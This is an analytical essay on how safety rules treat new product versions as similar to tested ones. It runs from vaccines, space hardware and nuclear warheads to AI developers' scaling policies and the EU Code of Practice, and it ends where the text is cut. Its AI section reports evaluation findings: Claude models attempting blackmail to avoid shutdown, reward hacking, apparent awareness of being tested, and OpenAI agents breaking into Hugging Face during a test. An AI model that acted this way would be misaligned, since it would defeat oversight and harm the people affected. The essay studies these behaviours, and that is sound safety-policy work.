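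### A cap on links: yellow fever vaccine

The yellow fever vaccine 17D contains a live, weakened form of a virus isolated in 1927 from a Ghanaian man named Asibi. Scientists weakened the virus by serial passage, which means growing it in tissue, using some of the result to infect fresh tissue, and repeating this many times. The virus changes slightly in the process, and these accumulated changes made the vaccine possible. But manufacturers kept passaging the virus to produce new lots, and it kept changing.

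*17DD and 17D-213/77 Yellow Fever Substrains Trigger a Balanced Cytokine Profile* reports that between 1938 and 1941 some lines of the vaccine virus came to produce only weak immunity, and others became more likely to damage the nervous system. In July 1941 people in Guanhães, Brazil, developed severe encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) after routine vaccination. Their vaccine came from a single line that was only 20 passages in tissue culture and three to five in chick embryos removed from its parent. The line was more harmful than its parent when researchers injected it into monkeys' brains. In a study comparing vaccines in people, 2% of those who received this line had reactions affecting the brain, which were especially common in children under 15.

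The seed lot system for making vaccines dates from 1942. A manufacturer grows one large batch of virus, thoroughly checks its potency, its sterility and how far the virus has been weakened, and stores it as the master seed. It grows a working seed from the master seed, and vaccine from the working seed. The World Health Organization (WHO) allows no more than these two passages. When the working seed runs out, the manufacturer grows more from the master seed rather than from the latest vaccine.

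The count starts at the seed, not at Asibi's virus. *The Present and Future of Yellow Fever Vaccines* gives passage numbers of 234 to 238 for the seeds of one vaccine line in use today and 285 to 286 for another. These large numbers barely weaken the argument, because manufacturers have tested the seeds themselves. Restarting the count takes a lot of work, however. *WHO working group meeting to amend WHO Recommendations* (Martin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the WHO recommendations of 2010, which call for testing both master and working seeds in monkeys for immunity and for harm to the nervous system and internal organs.

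A cap suits vaccine production because the steps are similar and the manufacturer wants the same product every time. A software developer wants each version to be better than the last, so it cannot rebuild every release from an old master copy without losing the improvements. Software releases also vary greatly in how much they change. Under a cap of three links, a developer can put a year's changes into one release and count it as one link, so the cap may encourage larger steps.

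### Comparing only with tested items: space hardware

Before launching a component, engineers qualify its design by showing that it can survive launch and space with some margin. Qualification by similarity lets them omit tests because the component resembles one they have already qualified. Under the US Department of Defense standard *Product Verification Requirements for Launch, Upper Stage, and Space Vehicles* (1999), engineers should generally rely on tests unless the component meets the criteria for similarity, or its design is simple with large margins and a proven method of analysis, inspection or demonstration is enough.

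The reference item must have qualified against criteria at least as strict as those for the new item. Engineers compare the two designs and their uses, and check the old test levels against the new requirements. Where the design, use or test conditions differ, they usually need to do further analysis and tests.

This comes close to requiring that someone tested the reference item, since there must be old test data to compare. But the definition requires only a "qualified" item, and similarity is itself one way to qualify. On its own, the definition would let a project cite a component that had qualified by similarity, as long as some test data came with it. The standard leaves the detailed criteria to a handbook. An organisation that wants to rule this out should state explicitly that the reference version must have had its own full assessment.

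Suppose a company tests valve A and accepts valve B because it resembles A. Valve C resembles B. If such chains of comparison are banned, the company has to compare C with A, and test C if the difference exceeds the tolerance. The measured difference between an accepted valve and a tested one then never exceeds the tolerance. The company has to run more tests, especially when its designs change quickly.

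The ban still leaves gaps where the test of A was incomplete. If A flew for ten minutes and C must work for ten years, the old test may be very weak evidence about C. A product can also change while its design stays the same. A guideline from the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation for space programs, gives criteria for retesting qualified hardware after a redesign, changes in manufacturing or environment, unexpected test results, rework or refurbishment. A valve from a new factory may therefore need testing even if its design is unchanged.

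### A limit on total change

The FDA uses a rule of this kind when it tells companies to judge a modified medical device by all the changes since its last clearance. Choosing the limit is the difficult part. An organisation can start with the margin demonstrated in the last full assessment and subtract an allowance for measurement error and for any changes made while the next assessment is under way.

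The tram that stopped in 40 metres would still be safe at 45, so its cumulative limit is 5 metres. If the measurements could be wrong by a metre, the operator can safely use only 4 of those metres. If a full assessment takes as long as two updates, and each update may add a metre, the operator should start the assessment when the measured distance reaches 42 metres. If the operator waited until 45, it would have to either stop all updates or exceed the limit.

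For a property that people can measure well, this rule requires the fewest full assessments, because it calls for one only when the property has really changed. But it needs a separate limit for each property and a baseline that changes only after a full assessment.

### A fixed date: nuclear power plants

Nuclear plants undergo a comprehensive periodic safety review, typically about ten years after they start operating and then every ten years until they close. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the practice in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013).

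The IAEA chose ten years because safety standards, scientific knowledge, the condition of ageing parts, and how people run the plant are likely to have changed by then. It also names the cumulative effects of modifications, which may harm safety or make the safety documents harder to find and use. The scattered description of MCAS on the 737 MAX is an example of the problem with documents.

A periodic review can find drift in the standard and in the conditions of use, even if nobody has modified the plant. According to a draft revision of the guide, IAEA (2025), reviewers assess the plant against current standards and operating practices, so a design approved under older standards is still checked against the current ones.

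Ten years would be far too long for most software, because a program with monthly updates would gain 120 links between reviews. An organisation can work out a safer interval by dividing the cumulative limit by the fastest rate of change it thinks credible. For a tram with a 5-metre limit and updates that could add 4 metres a year, this gives 15 months. The drawbacks of a fixed date are that the organisation must do the work even when little has changed, and that people may put off a known problem until the next review.

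### Events that require a full assessment

Besides the ten-year review, the IAEA's draft relies on routine reviews and special reviews after major safety events, which it describes together as the primary means of ensuring safety. *MIL-STD-1540D*, the US military standard for space hardware, also calls for tests when a project plans to use new designs or manufacturing processes with unproven margins.

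Event rules take little work while nothing happens, and they direct attention to a specific doubt. But an incident often comes after the harm, as at Guanhães, so organisations should also include earlier events: a failed prediction, a new group of users, a new task, or an old part with a new function. Someone must also have the authority to insist on the assessment, or managers may waive the rule, as NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings.

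### When nobody can repeat the original test

All of these rules end in a full assessment, which is not always possible. The United States last carried out an explosive nuclear test in 1992, and most of its warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s. Their parts deteriorate, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) replaces them through life-extension programs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* explains that the agency rebuilds some components as closely as possible to their original specifications because modifying them would require a nuclear test. Still, a rebuilt warhead is not identical to the one engineers tested.

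NNSA's *Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2007) argued for a new design. It called the existing warheads safe and reliable, but warned that small changes would accumulate with each refurbishment and erode confidence over the long term. The warheads had little room for such changes. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* explains that Cold War designers wanted the most explosive power for the least weight, which left some designs close to failing their requirements. A heavier replacement could have wider margins, explosives less prone to accidental detonation, and better protection against unauthorised use.

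But the replacement would not have an explosive test either. NNSA planned to rely on simulations, non-nuclear experiments and the new warhead's descent from a design that had been tested but never deployed. This was another similarity argument, based on one larger change from a tested design instead of many small ones. Some people rejected both options. They argued that no nuclear test had directly validated the new design tools, that life extension was weakening the link to the old tests, and that only new explosive tests could maintain confidence.

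Congress refused to fund the replacement two years in a row, and Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, judged the program "effectively dead". JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, later gave the most thorough answer to the technical argument in *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009). NNSA had asked JASON specifically about accumulated changes. JASON found no evidence that these had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads, and it expected that similar life-extension work could keep the warheads in service for decades with no loss of confidence.

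In *JASON and Replacement Warheads*, Kristensen and Oelrich (2009) called JASON's study an "unambiguous rejection" of the claim that the United States must replace warheads to keep them reliable. On the evidence available in 2009, that seems right. NNSA had described how confidence might erode, but JASON looked for signs of this and found none. The finding depended on continued work, however. JASON warned that the program for inspecting stockpiled warheads was becoming inadequate, and that instability and poor working conditions threatened the expertise every option relied on.

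JASON also reported that the military had modified its requirements for some warheads to maintain their certification. It attributed this to a better understanding of how the original weapons performed, not to ageing or other changes. The modifications may well reflect legitimate learning, but outsiders cannot check the evidence because JASON's detailed report is classified.

A method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which JASON considered suitable, partly replaces repeated tests here. Engineers estimate how far a component is from failing and compare that margin with the uncertainty in the estimate. In an invented example, a component needs 100 units of energy to work. The original delivers 130, with an uncertainty of 10, so its margin of 30 is three times the uncertainty. After several changes, the estimate is 124, and the uncertainty has grown to 16 because the old tests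 no longer match the component as well. The margin has fallen by only a fifth, to 24, but it is now just one and a half times the uncertainty, a decline that an assessor tracking only the energy estimate would mostly miss.

### What the United States has decided since

The United States now extends old warhead designs and is also developing a new one. *США испытали корпус перспективной термоядерной боеголовки W93* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, dates the start of the W93 program to May 2022 and puts expected production in the mid-2030s. The program moved into engineering and manufacturing development in September 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). The Navy describes the W93 as the country's first new warhead program in nearly four decades.

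The Navy justifies the W93 by the need for flexibility and an uninterrupted deterrent at sea, so the warhead does not show that NNSA was right about accumulated change. Its engineers are collecting direct evidence about the parts they can test. Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, reports that Sandia National Laboratories launched a research rocket to collect physical data for checking its simulations, about two years before the W93's first planned flight test.

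President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025, but it was unclear whether he meant explosions. In February 2026 a State Department official said that the United States would test on an "equal basis" with China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). A month later another official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like (Newsmax, 2026, *State Dept*). On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion in Nevada that used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported afterwards that Washington had still not made clear whether explosive nuclear tests would resume.

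Both officials justified testing by citing what they said rivals were doing, not doubts about refurbished warheads. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that if explosive tests resumed, other nations would test too and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

### The harm done by waiting

Developers reasonably object that frequent full assessments delay improvements, and that people are harmed in the meantime. Comparing each new version with all approved versions caused such delays in the simulations of medical software. The warheads raise a similar problem, because staying very close to the tested design means doing without the proposed safety and security features inside the nuclear package. JASON found that engineers could add these features to existing missile warheads only by reusing parts from other warheads or replacing the design.

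A developer can estimate whether delaying an update for a full assessment is worthwhile. Suppose an update to an infusion pump would prevent two serious injuries a month, and the assessment would take three months. Six injuries that the update would have prevented would then happen during the delay. Suppose also that the update might interact with earlier changes and cause 50 injuries a month for four months before anyone traced the fault, or 200 in all. If the assessment would certainly find the fault, waiting is better when the chance of such a fault is above 3%, because 3% of 200 is six. If the assessment would find it only half the time, the chance has to be above 6%.

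This calculation applies only to harm that the new update would cause. If the worry is about changes already in use, holding back the update does not protect anyone from those changes. The developer should then assess the current version while people continue to use it, or return users to the last assessed version if the danger is serious enough. Nuclear plants generally keep running during a periodic review for the same reason.

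A developer can also reduce the delay by starting the assessment before changes reach the cumulative limit, releasing the update to a small group first, or releasing an urgent repair separately from new features. An urgent repair still belongs on the list of changes, and its approval should expire unless the next full assessment covers it.

### A table for the decision

The US military standard for space hardware lists factors to consider when setting test requirements, including how critical the item is to the mission, how similar it is to qualified items, and the cost of repair and retest. The table below combines similar factors for a chain of versions. It shows drift as a share of the cumulative limit for whichever property is closest to its limit. "Serious" means the harm could kill someone or could not be undone.

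| Drift since the last assessed version | Possible harm | Full assessment is cheap | Full assessment is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under half the limit | Minor | Accept by comparison until the next fixed date | Accept by comparison until the next fixed date |
| Under half the limit | Serious | Assess before release | Test each change and its interactions; assess fully on the fixed date |
| Half the limit or more | Minor | Assess before release | Release, and start a full assessment now |
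| Half the limit or more | Serious | Assess before release | Release to a small group only, until a full assessment is complete |
| Over the limit, or unknown | Minor | Assess before release | Keep the current version, and assess before any further release |
| Over the limit, or unknown | Serious | Stop releases and assess at once | Stop releases, assess, and return to the last assessed version if it is safer |

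A version with a new use or an unexplained incident belongs in the last two rows, even if the product has barely changed. The half-limit threshold is a default. An organisation whose assessments take a long time should choose a lower one.

The hospital's program at 92% has used three points of a five-point limit, and a missed disease can kill. If the hospital can run a full assessment on stored scans in a week, it should do so before accepting another update. If the assessment would need a year-long study of new patients, the hospital can try the update in one clinic while the study runs, with a doctor also reading every scan.

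## How AI developers and regulators treat a new model as like an old one

Companies that build large AI models release new versions every few months and change them between releases. They cannot repeat every safety test each time, so they need a rule for deciding when a new model differs enough from an old one to need new tests. A series of versions can drift far from where it started if the rule compares the new model with the wrong version, measures the wrong difference, or never adds up small changes.

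### What counts as a new version

A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text. This stage, called pre-training, sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Further training adjusts those numbers so that the model follows instructions, refuses certain requests or solves harder problems. The developer can also change the model's behaviour without changing these numbers, by rewriting the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's first message), connecting new tools such as a web browser, or letting the model use more computing power on each answer.

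| Change | Invented example | Old evidence that becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | A larger successor | Nearly all of it |
| Further training | An extra month of practice at programming | Tests of ability and behaviour |
| New system prompt | An instruction to be warmer with users | Tests of behaviour |
| New tool | Access to the user's email | Tests of what an attacker could make the model do |
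| More computing power per answer | Ten times as long to work on a problem | Tests of ability |
| Different filters | A looser block on chemistry questions | Tests of misuse |

A product's name is a poor guide to how similar a new model is to the old one, because a company can keep one name through many updates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats all such variants as versions of one model. It is a set of commitments that companies can use to comply with the European Union's AI Act. When a developer estimates a model's risk, it has to consider every version that contributes to that risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. When the developer compares two models, it compares a single version of each. An assessor should check that the two versions match, since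 a new model with its filters on may score lower than an old one with its filters off simply because it refuses to answer.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define a single model more broadly, to include the large pre-training run and everything the same company does to the model afterwards. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is a guide to who has legal duties, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. It could also miss accumulated changes. If five companies in turn each add a fifth of the original computing power, and regulators judge each company separately, none of them passes the threshold, although together they have used as much computing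 power as the original training.

### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the most explicit rule of any large developer. Anthropic routinely ran quick preliminary tests, and it carried out a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description if either of these was true:

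- its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to serious risks;
- six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute measures a new model's performance gain by how much more training computation the old model would have needed to match it. If the old model would have needed four times as much, effective compute has grown fourfold, whether the gain came from more chips or better methods.

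Anthropic's reference version was the last assessed version, so small gains accumulated. Suppose each release raises effective compute by a factor of 1.2. After seven releases the total is 1.2⁷, or about 3.6. After eight it is about 4.3, which passes the threshold of four, so the eighth release needs a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had compared each release only with the one before, the factor would have been 1.2 every time and would never have reached the threshold.

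Anthropic measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of further training. A set interval, like the ten years between nuclear plant reviews, prompts a new assessment even when nobody knows which property is changing. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

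It is less clear that fourfold was the right limit. A cumulative limit should be based on the margin that the last full assessment demonstrated, as Anthropic's original 2023 policy intended. That policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the dangerous level of capability, which would have covered a fourfold increase with some room left. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next tests, but it kept the fourfold limit, which then had no measured margin to justify it. In a published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests could not predict a buffer with confidence, and that in one area it had not designed them to do so.

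In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the other interval from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a good reason, and it applies to any organisation that requires full assessments more often than its staff can do them properly. The longer interval also means that Anthropic could rely on old evidence about a model for twice as long. Anthropic recorded both changes and its reasons for them.

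The fourfold trigger measured only ability. A model could become more deceptive or more eager to please without any change in its effective compute. Until six months had passed, it would then have received a full assessment only if the officer chose to require one.

### How Anthropic used the rule for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), a supplement to the Opus 4 safety report, explains that the new model met neither condition for "notably more capable" and so did not need a comprehensive assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that, on this basis, the whole addendum was optional.

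Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests anyway, looking mainly for unexpected differences from Opus 4. For the main test of behaviour, an automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, many involving extreme situations such as a request for help obtaining nuclear weapons. Anthropic had updated this test and its set of harmful requests since releasing Opus 4, but it reported results for both models side by side. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the effects of the updates for differences between the models.

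Most of the results were reassuring. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4, so it failed less than half as often. It cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. It refused harmless requests slightly more often, but still in fewer than one case in a thousand.

A new model can be as safe as the old one and still behave badly. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in a simulated scenario where a model could avoid being shut down only by blackmailing someone. It found no significant difference between the two, and said that both attempted blackmail at worryingly high rates. A reviewer who asked only whether Opus 4.1 was as safe as Opus 4 could have marked this test as a pass.

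Opus 4.1 also did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model uses a trick to meet the literal requirements of a task, such as writing a program that prints the expected answer without computing it. The average rate was the same for both models, but Anthropic thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to do this in real use. A difference this small is no reason to stop a release, but it belongs on the running list of changes in case the next model is slightly worse again.

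Anthropic also saw what looked like a slight increase in signs that the model suspected it was being tested. This concerned Anthropic because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. If this tendency grows with each version, the same score on the same test becomes weaker evidence each time, while the pass mark stays the same.

The comparison also relied on short similarity arguments. Anthropic ran the blackmail tests on versions still in training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models. It also built the automated auditor from Opus 4, the reference version, so the auditor may have shared some of that model's blind spots. The results still have some value, but a reviewer tracing the evidence should note both limitations.

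Under the rule, Opus 4 remained the reference after the shorter tests on Opus 4.1, because it was still the last model with a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic would therefore have had to compare the next model with Opus 4.

### Risk Reports and the 2026 policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy, best known for removing the pledge to pause, also removed the fourfold trigger. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report must set out the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify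 that risk.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than *all* the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

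The new rule requires less of the reference version than the old one did. A previous Risk Report, a system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) or any "other public artifact" can count as public analysis. Suppose Anthropic releases a slightly better model every two months, each with a short analysis in its system card. Each analysis moves the reference forward, so no model is significantly more capable than the one it is compared with. The moving reference would do little harm if every system card contained thorough tests, as Shapiro argued about medical devices. But the policy doesn't require this, and it doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

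The regular Risk Reports limit the drift. They are due whether or not anyone thinks the models have changed, and they must state the absolute level of risk, not only the difference from an earlier model. A model released just after one report's coverage date could go up to about seven months before a report covers it, because that report can appear up to 30 days after the coverage date and the next one up to six months later. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, so some similarity arguments will remain in the reports.

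Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition "a very high bar". The trust that helps to oversee the company can also request an outside review.

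Anthropic has made a narrower commitment that compares new models with a fixed model instead of the previous version. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had become harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that the tests for this were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but published the sabotage report anyway. Because the comparison is always with Opus 4.5, small improvements over several versions can add up to require a report, even if no version clearly exceeds the one before it.

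### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company prepares for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. The first version, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The second version, from April 2025, sets no compute threshold. It applies to new frontier models, to changes in the conditions of use that mean existing reports on a model's abilities or safeguards no longer apply, and to smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in abilities.

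A trigger based on surprise can miss a steady decline or rise. If a developer expects each update to be a little better at finding weaknesses in software, and each one is, no update is a surprise. The High and Critical capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework are a stronger protection because they apply to the model itself, not to its difference from a predecessor. They work like the 50-metre limit on the tram, if OpenAI tests often enough to notice when a model crosses one.

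In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was revising the framework. The month before, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

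This matters for similarity arguments because the danger came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, and a check made only at release cannot help with versions that are never released. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable training runs, and The Next Web reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Monitoring provides direct evidence about each version during development, however closely that version resembles an earlier one.

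Under the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It doesn't specify whether Google should compare the later version with the one it assessed or with the one immediately before it.

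All three companies have therefore replaced a numerical threshold with a judgment. They had some reason to, since effective compute was hard to measure and did not capture gains from further training. But an outsider could at least ask Anthropic whether effective compute had grown fourfold since a named model, and would find it much harder to show that a company was wrong to call an increase immaterial.

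### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules for treating one AI model as like another are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on similar models. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from the time.

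The Code asks developers to assess "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk separately, a developer may treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code appeared, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
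2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The first half of condition 1 resembles the US rule that let nearly all later surgical meshes trace back to unassessed ones from before 1976. It lets a model that was on sale before 10 July 2025 serve as a reference without an assessment under the Code. The effect should be smaller here, because a new model cannot be noticeably more capable than its reference, and the best models of early 2025 are now well behind the best current ones. The exception matters most for small, cheap models that have only recently become as capable as the best models of early 2025.

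A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than its reference for a given risk if it meets three further conditions:

1. After looking for new dangers, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" (quick standard tests) are all equal to or lower than those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
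3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for errors of measurement and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

This approach compares favourably with the rules for medical devices. It covers behaviour and safeguards as well as scores, and the developer must look for new kinds of harm before relying on the comparison. The developer must also judge each risk separately, so it cannot make a general claim of similarity. For example, a small model with extra training in programming might be similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

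### Which duties no longer apply

| Duty under the Code | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Yes, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones | No, for the risk in question |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Yes | No, for the risk in question |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models | No, if similar for every identified risk |
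| Public summary of the report | Yes, where it helps to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Report to the AI Office at release | Yes | Yes, with the reasons for claiming similarity |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The developer still has to explain its similarity argument to the AI Office, but the public may not see it, because the exemption the developer is claiming also removes the duty to publish a summary. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how often developers have used the exemption or whether they used it properly.

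### Can a model accepted by similarity be the next reference?

The Code doesn't directly address whether a model that used the exemption can serve as a reference model for a later one. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", so the answer depends on whether a model that used the exemption counts as having done so.

On a loose reading, a model exempted from outside evaluation has still completed the full process, because the exemption is part of the rules for that process and the developer has followed them. On a strict reading, the model has presumably not completed it, because if its reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the process that it skipped or reduced.

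Suppose model A, which had a full assessment, scores 40 on a cyberattack skills test, and the developer regards one extra point as minor. On the strict reading, the developer must compare every later model with A, so none can score more than 41. On the loose reading, model B can score 41 and become the reference for model C at 42, and the eleventh model in the chain can score 50. Disregarding minor increases then lets them add up, as does the rule that one extra metre never matters to a tram.

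The strict reading, that a model accepted by similarity cannot be a reference, seems better. The Code tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a chain of comparisons does little for that aim. The AI Office could settle the question by stating the strict reading explicitly. Until then, a cautious developer can cite only models that had every part of the full assessment.

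A chain would also weaken the rule about a reference model that loses its status. If A turns out to be dangerous, the developer has six months to deal with B, which relied on A. If C relied on B, C might keep its exemption until B also lost its reference status, and its developer might then have another six months. Pelvic meshes similarly stayed on sale after their predicate, ProteGen, was withdrawn.

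### Changes to a model that is already on sale

The Code also covers changes after release. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation, such as further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a new use or a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

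This approach handles small changes fairly well because it checks the model against the reasons in the last report, not against last week's version. Five minor changes that together invalidate those reasons would require an update, even if none would alone. But the developer has to notice that the reasons no longer hold. The Code asks it to run quick evaluations throughout the model's life, at points it can choose by time, training computation, number of users or other measures. A developer that runs these evaluations only after large changes could miss the combined effect of small ones.

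California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, gives developers more discretion. Since January 2026, it has required a public report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they decide whether a model qualifies. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit both this law and the EU Code.

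SB 53 adds up changes when determining whether a model counts as a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. But the law has no similar total for deciding whether a modification is substantial. When a company's framework defines that term, it matters whether the definition measures change from the previous version or from the last one that had a public report.

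### The rules side by side

| Rule | Reference version | Measure of difference | Are small changes added up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Last comprehensively assessed model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All models with a public risk analysis | "Significantly more capable", in Anthropic's judgment | Mainly through regular Risk Reports |
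| OpenAI, April 2025 | Existing reports on abilities and safeguards | Whether they still apply, or an unexpected gain | Partly, through fixed capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An earlier version, not clearly specified | New capabilities or a material gain | Unclear |
| EU Code, similar models | A safe reference model | Quick tests, known differences and new ways to cause harm | Yes, on the strict reading |
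| EU Code, changes after release | Last report to the AI Office | Whether its reasons still hold | Yes, if the developer checks the total |
| SB 53 | An existing frontier model | The developer's own definition | Depends on the definition |

Anthropic's earlier rule is the only one in the table with a named reference, a number and a time limit. The number was based on effective compute, which was the wrong measure for many risks, but a developer could keep the rule's structure and use several measures instead, including some of behaviour.

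### Should smaller models be exempt?

The case for an exemption is strongest for a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate one that has already been tested. Developers often release the two together. If the smaller model does worse on every relevant test, a second full assessment would probably find little and take a lot of work. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. Few outside experts are qualified to do them, and assessing the weaker model would take their time away from the most capable one. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause on safer models as one of those that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

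However, a lower score doesn't always mean a lower risk. Suppose a large model succeeds at one step of a cyberattack in 20% of attempts, and its small sibling succeeds in 10% but costs a twentieth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with the large model, an attacker can make twenty with the small one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 20% for the large model. The small model is therefore more dangerous whenever the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. A developer applying the Code's third condition could catch this, since cost and ease of use are among the things it ought to consider, but could not catch it from the benchmark scores alone.

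Small models may also have weaker safeguards. A small model trained to imitate a large one can acquire much of its ability but less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Code tells developers to consider differences in safeguards, but only known ones, and the quick tests may not check for such differences. The developer should therefore attack both models' safeguards with the same methods before claiming that they are alike.

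Another objection is that the developer itself decides whether its new model is similar, and deciding that it is exempts the model from the outside evaluation that might have shown otherwise. A workable compromise would keep the exemption but have independent evaluators test a random sample of the exempt models each year. Sampling one model in ten would preserve most of the saving, and developers could not know in advance which of their similarity arguments would be checked. Developers could also publish a one-page notice for each exempt model, naming its reference model and the date of that model's full assessment. This would take very little work and would let outsiders trace the chain of similarity arguments.

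## A worked review of a run of AI releases

Outsiders can already trace part of some chains, even without a notice for every model. Two public records from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to attempt this. One gives a score for each of OpenAI's leading models, but the score measures ability, not safety. The other is Anthropic's series of risk ratings for its own models. These ratings concern safety, but they are words such as "low", which a reviewer cannot add up.

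### Eleven OpenAI models on one scale

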